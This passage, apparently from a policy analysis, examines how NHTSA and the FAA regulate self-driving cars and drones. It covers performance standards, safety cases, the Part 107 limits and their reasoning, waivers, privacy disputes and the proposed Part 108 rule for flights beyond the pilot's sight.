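A standard for the driving itself could fill that gap, and NHTSA announced in March 2026 that it had begun work on one. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) says the aim is to set requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. On 30 July NHTSA added a three-year, $5 million partnership with an arm of SAE International to gather data for the standards. If NHTSA removes the old obstacles before that work is complete, vehicles without steering wheels will for a time need neither an exemption nor a driving test.

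The law makes such a standard difficult to write. A federal safety standard must be "objective", which since the 1970s has meant that a test must give identical results when repeated under identical conditions. Braking distance can be tested this way, but city traffic never repeats itself exactly. If NHTSA used the same dummy pedestrians in the same places every time, a manufacturer could program the car to stop there without detecting them. In 2016, DOT believed that it already had the authority to vary its tests, but suggested that Congress confirm this.

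Regulators could instead require a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case can cover things that no single test can, such as how a company finds and corrects its own mistakes. In June 2026 the United States voted for a United Nations technical regulation on automated driving that requires a safety case, a safety management system and monitoring after deployment. The vote alone did not oblige American companies to submit anything to NHTSA, which would first have to write the requirements into its own rules.

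Until it does, the objection to the 2016 letters applies to safety cases too. If a company doesn't share its safety case, nobody outside the company can check whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Even if companies had to submit their safety cases, NHTSA would need staff who could find the flaws in a document written to persuade them.

NHTSA responds that it has not left safety to the companies. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, called the policy "a balanced approach", combining industry guidance and fewer barriers with strong enforcement while the agency develops performance requirements. The updated guidance, the first since 2017, covers dealings with emergency services, remote assistance, safety management and what a car does after a crash. The recalls partly support this defence. But enforcement usually begins after something goes wrong on the road, and ten years after the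 2016 policy NHTSA still had no standard for how well a car must drive itself.

### Bills in Congress

NHTSA cannot raise the 2,500-vehicle limit or adopt pre-market approval without a new statute. In 2017, the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have raised the limit, but it did not become law. The limit was unchanged when Zoox received its exemption in July 2026.

Congress sometimes puts vehicle safety provisions into the large highway bills it passes every few years, and the latest bill was behind schedule. According to NACo (2026), the national association of county governments, the leaders of the House transportation committee introduced a $580 billion, five-year bill in May. Congress had until 30 September to renew the existing programmes. By late July the Senate committee chair, Shelley Moore Capito, was seeking to extend them to 11 December, according to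 Ogozalek (2026), *Capito eyes highway extension through Dec. 11 in spending stopgap*. In mid-November campaigners were still petitioning Democrats to abandon the new bill, according to Wilson (2026), *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*. Any vehicle bill that Congress does not pass before the session ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

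## Drones: permitting the lowest-risk flights first

The FAA started from a ban on uncertified aircraft, so it had to decide which drones could safely fly without a certificate. Under section 333 of the 2012 Act, these drones could not endanger other aircraft or the public, or threaten national security. DOT had to consider a drone's size, weight, speed and capability, how close it would fly to airports and populated areas, and whether the operator could see it.

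Section 332 of the same Act also called for a rule on small drones, but it did not let DOT waive the airworthiness certificate requirement, so the FAA relied on section 333. Matternet, a drone delivery company, argued that Congress had given the agency a "blank slate" and that older aviation law need not apply. The FAA replied that Congress had made an exception only for airworthiness certificates. Part 107 therefore still requires operators to register their drones and a certified pilot to fly or supervise each flight.

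### Matching each limit to a danger

A typical light aircraft weighs between 1,300 and 6,000 pounds at take-off, while Part 107 covers drones under 55 pounds. A falling drone would therefore usually do much less damage. But the FAA identified two dangers that arise because the pilot is on the ground. The pilot may not see another aircraft in time to avoid it, and may lose control if the radio link fails. Each of the main limits addresses one of these dangers:

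| Limit | Main danger | The FAA's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The drone stays where the pilot can see it with the naked eye | Collision | Onboard cameras gave either a narrow view or a wide one with too little detail |
| Daylight, or twilight with lights visible for three miles | Collision | At night a drone is a point of light whose distance is hard to judge |
| 400 feet above the ground, or within 400 feet of a structure | Collision | Crewed aircraft are much more common above 500 feet, and generally have to keep clear of structures |
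| 100 mph | Loss of control | A fast drone is harder to control and does more harm |
| No flight over uninvolved people in the open | Loss of control | An uncertified drone is more likely to fail, and could fall on someone |

Some commenters thought 100 mph was too fast. At that speed a drone covers more than a quarter of a mile in ten seconds, and its pilot could easily lose sight of it. The FAA answered that the limits apply together, so a pilot who can't keep a drone in view at 100 mph has to fly it more slowly.

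Matternet raised a better objection to the ban on flying over people. A drone that fails in flight keeps moving forward as it falls, so someone several feet ahead may be in as much danger as someone directly below. The FAA considered a minimum distance from bystanders but could not find one that suited every flight. A 5-pound drone moving at 15 mph in a remote area needs less room than a 54-pound one moving at 100 mph in a city. Part 107 instead requires the pilot to make sure the drone would pose no undue hazard if it went out of control. This performance-based rule depends heavily on the pilot's judgement.

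### Why weight alone is a coarse measure

The 55-pound limit puts drones with very different kinetic energies in one class. A drone's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed. At the top of the class, a 25-kilogram drone flying at 100 mph (44.7 metres per second) carries about 25,000 joules. A 2-kilogram drone at 15 metres per second carries 225 joules, less than a hundredth as much. The larger drone has 12.5 times the mass, and its higher speed multiplies the energy by about nine.

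The speed limit doesn't cap the energy of a falling drone, either. A 2-kilogram drone that lost power while hovering at 400 feet would hit the ground with about 2,400 joules, ignoring air resistance. Air resistance would reduce this considerably, but the drone could still hit someone much harder than it would in level flight at 15 metres per second.

The FAA had considered a separate "micro" class when it proposed Part 107 in 2015. Drones of up to 2 kilograms could have flown over people if they were made of materials that break or yield on impact and flew no faster than 30 knots, about 15 metres per second. The pilot would have had to fly by hand and stay at least five nautical miles from any airport. Some commenters found these conditions too restrictive, while others, including the Air Line Pilots Association, thought such flights would still be unsafe. The FAA left the class out of Part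 107 and asked an advisory committee for a better approach. The committee reported in April 2016, and by October DOT was drafting a separate rule on flight over people.

### The pilot's test

To qualify as a remote pilot, a person must be at least 16 and pass a security check and a written test on subjects such as airspace, weather and emergency procedures. People who already hold an ordinary pilot's certificate can take an online course instead of the test if they have had a recent flight review. The FAA put the out-of-pocket cost at $150. There is no flight test, so a person can qualify without ever having flown a drone, whereas the old rules normally required 250 flight hours.

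### Waivers and test sites as sources of evidence

Operators can apply for a waiver from most of these limits. The applicant describes the flight and shows that it can be done safely under the waiver's conditions, and the FAA asks for more evidence the further the flight departs from the rule. For example, a ski resort that wanted to fly at night could point out that few aircraft passed overhead. The FAA refused to exempt whole industries because a flight's safety depends on where and how it takes place, and not every ski resort is remote.

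The FAA also planned to use the waivers to inform later rules. It would record which limits people most often asked to exceed and which technology and practices they used to stay safe. It would then compare the conditions of each waiver with accident reports and inspectors' observations.

This is a sensible way to learn, but the evidence has two weaknesses. Companies that can prepare a convincing application are probably more careful than average, so their record may make a relaxed limit look safer than it would be for everyone. The second weakness is that Part 107 requires an accident report only for a serious injury, loss of consciousness or at least $500 of property damage. A near miss with a helicopter would not have to be reported, although the FAA could learn more about collision risk from it than from a broken window.

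Six test sites around the country, all operating by December 2015, gave the FAA another source of evidence. The National Science and Technology Council presented them as a way to test safely, and described a project there, based on NASA research, on managing large numbers of low-flying drones. But Congress had not appropriated money for the sites' operations or research. UPS told the FAA that the sites' fees exceeded the benefit to their customers, and that many companies preferred to get a section 333 exemption and test on their own land.

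Later programmes used ordinary operations to gather evidence. The FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations* describes a "phased, incremental approach", including a pilot programme that tested drone operations from 2017 to 2020. A successor, BEYOND, ended in 2025, but its second phase will examine flights at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders, according to Daleo (2026) in *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration*.

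### The dispute over going step by step

Amazon and several farm bureaus objected that leaving flights beyond the pilot's sight to a later rule would delay the benefits of those flights. Delivery companies and large farms had the most to gain from them, because a drone that has to stay in view can't carry a parcel across town or survey thousands of acres in one trip.

The Coalition of Airline Pilots Associations, by contrast, objected to lower standards adopted "in the name of expedience" and wanted a single system that could eventually cover pilotless aircraft as large as airliners.

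The FAA replied that holding back the safest flights until it had solved the problems of the riskiest would delay benefits needlessly, and that early flights would supply data for later rules. It also said that waivers would help companies whose technology was ahead of the rules. The reply is a good answer to the airline pilots, since a drone photographing a roof needs few of the safeguards of an airliner. It is a weaker answer to Amazon, because a company can't plan a national delivery network around waivers it may not get. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center suggested regular deadlines for the later rules, but the FAA pointed to its existing plans and reviews and set no dates.

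### Forecasts of benefits and drones

The FAA forecast a net social benefit of between $733 million and $9.0 billion over five years. The range is wide because the agency used two independent forecasts of drone sales. It also reasoned that private benefits would exceed private costs, since nobody has to operate a drone. That is plausible for the operator, but a roofing company deciding whether to buy a drone may give little weight to the risk to a neighbour. Drones could reduce other risks by replacing some dangerous crewed flights, such as inspections of towers and bridges.

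The National Science and Technology Council repeated an FAA estimate that more than 600,000 drones would be registered for commercial use by August 2017. The FAA counted only about 110,000 at the end of that year, and the number was still below 600,000 in 2024. The shortfall makes the high estimate of benefits look doubtful, though it doesn't show that Part 107 failed.

### Privacy

A drone that complies with Part 107 can still film someone's back garden. About 180 comments on the proposed rule raised privacy issues. The privacy group EPIC wanted the FAA to restrict how drone operators collected and used data, and argued that the 2012 Act required the agency to address privacy before opening the airspace to drones. It also pointed out that the FAA had already imposed privacy conditions on the test sites.

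The FAA answered that it was a safety agency, that the Act did not mention privacy in its provisions on drones, and that it had not regulated the cameras pilots had carried for decades. It had set the conditions for the test sites under its contracting power, which did not extend to the public. It supported a separate effort, led by the Commerce Department, to agree on voluntary practices.

EPIC challenged Part 107 in the federal appeals court in Washington. In June 2018 the court dismissed the case because EPIC had not shown that the rule injured the organisation or any of its members. The judges therefore did not decide whether the FAA should have written privacy rules.

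The FAA's reading of its powers was reasonable, but the dispute shows a gap in the Council's approach. A sector regulator may have clear authority over a product and none over a harm it causes. State laws on trespass and voyeurism cover some such harms, but they vary by state.

### How far this is a case about AI

Part 107 is mainly about remote control, but it also permits a drone to fly itself. A farmer can program a route over a field and let the software follow it. The remote pilot must still be able to redirect the drone, for example by making it climb, land or return home, and may not be in charge of more than one drone at a time.

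The FAA kept this requirement because it lacked data showing that onboard equipment could detect other aircraft as well as a person could. Supporters of automation argued that a computer can make hundreds of small corrections a second. That is a good reason to let software stabilise a drone, but weaker evidence that the software will detect an approaching helicopter.

The agency also declined to require geofencing, software that keeps a drone out of restricted areas, although pilots' groups and EPIC had asked for it. It knew of no performance standards for the software and no complete, current database of restricted areas, and it could not show that the benefits would justify the cost. A pilot might also need to override the software in an emergency.

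Part 107 therefore avoids the hardest question about AI, which is how to judge software that replaces a human operator. NHTSA had to consider that question for self-driving cars, whereas the FAA could rely on a person watching the drone. Nobody can do that once the drone is out of sight, which helps explain why the FAA had no clear path to fully autonomous flight in 2016.

### Which limits the FAA has relaxed

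The National Science and Technology Council reported that the FAA planned to relax its restrictions as experience showed how to do so safely. The first major changes took effect in April 2021, four and a half years after the report. Pilots may now fly at night without a waiver if their training or testing is up to date and the drone carries lights visible for three miles.

The 2021 rule on flight over people is also more precise than the abandoned 2-kilogram class. It exempts drones of 250 grams or less from impact testing, provided they have no exposed rotating parts that could cut skin. Manufacturers of heavier drones must show that a collision would injure a person no more severely than a rigid object transferring 11 foot-pounds (about 15 joules) of energy. A less protective category allows 25 foot-pounds (about 34 joules) but bars flights over open-air crowds. A heavier drone can instead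 qualify with an airworthiness certificate. A 2-kilogram drone carrying 225 joules could meet the 15-joule standard only if very little of its energy reached the person, perhaps because it crumpled or opened a parachute.

At the same time, the FAA introduced remote identification, which requires most drones to broadcast an identifier, their position and the position of their control station or take-off point, so that the authorities can trace the operator. Full enforcement began in March 2024. The requirement doesn't restrict what the operator may film.

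Recommendation 8, on automated air traffic management, has advanced mainly for drones. Since 2018, an automated system has let drone operators across much of the country get permission within seconds to fly near airports. It checks their requests against maps of approved altitudes. Human controllers still direct airliners, largely by voice.

Rules for flights beyond the pilot's sight took longest. In the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024, Congress gave the agency four months to propose a rule and 16 months after that to finish it. The FAA missed the first deadline by almost a year and published its proposal, known as Part 108, on 7 August 2025. Badgi (2026), in *Beyond Line of Sight*, sees possible benefits for emergency response, infrastructure inspection and deliveries, but considers the design of the safety system decisive.

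The proposal relies much more on automation than Part 107 does. Software would do most of the flying, while a "flight coordinator" without a pilot's certificate monitored the flight and intervened if necessary. Manufacturers would declare that their drones met standards accepted by the FAA, which is closer to the self-certification of cars than to the certification of airliners. Automated services would help keep drones apart.

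The proposed weight limit is 1,320 pounds, as much as some of the light aircraft the FAA compared drones with in 2016. Low weight was the main reason for treating drones leniently then, but the largest drones allowed under the proposal would not be light. The case for their safety would depend on their software, the design standards and where they flew.

The sharpest dispute is about who gives way. Under Part 107, a drone yields to every other aircraft. Ryan (2026) explains in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that, under the proposal, some crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position electronically would have to yield to drones. There would be exceptions near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. Pilots would probably struggle to yield reliably, because the FAA acknowledged in 2016 that a remote pilot would probably see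 a crewed aircraft before its pilot saw the drone. In practice, the rule would pressure owners of older aircraft to buy a transmitter.

The FAA reopened comments on this part of the proposal in January 2026. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance. The final rule went to the White House for review on 10 July and was due by 7 December. On 3 December, Ryan reported that the rule was still at the White House.
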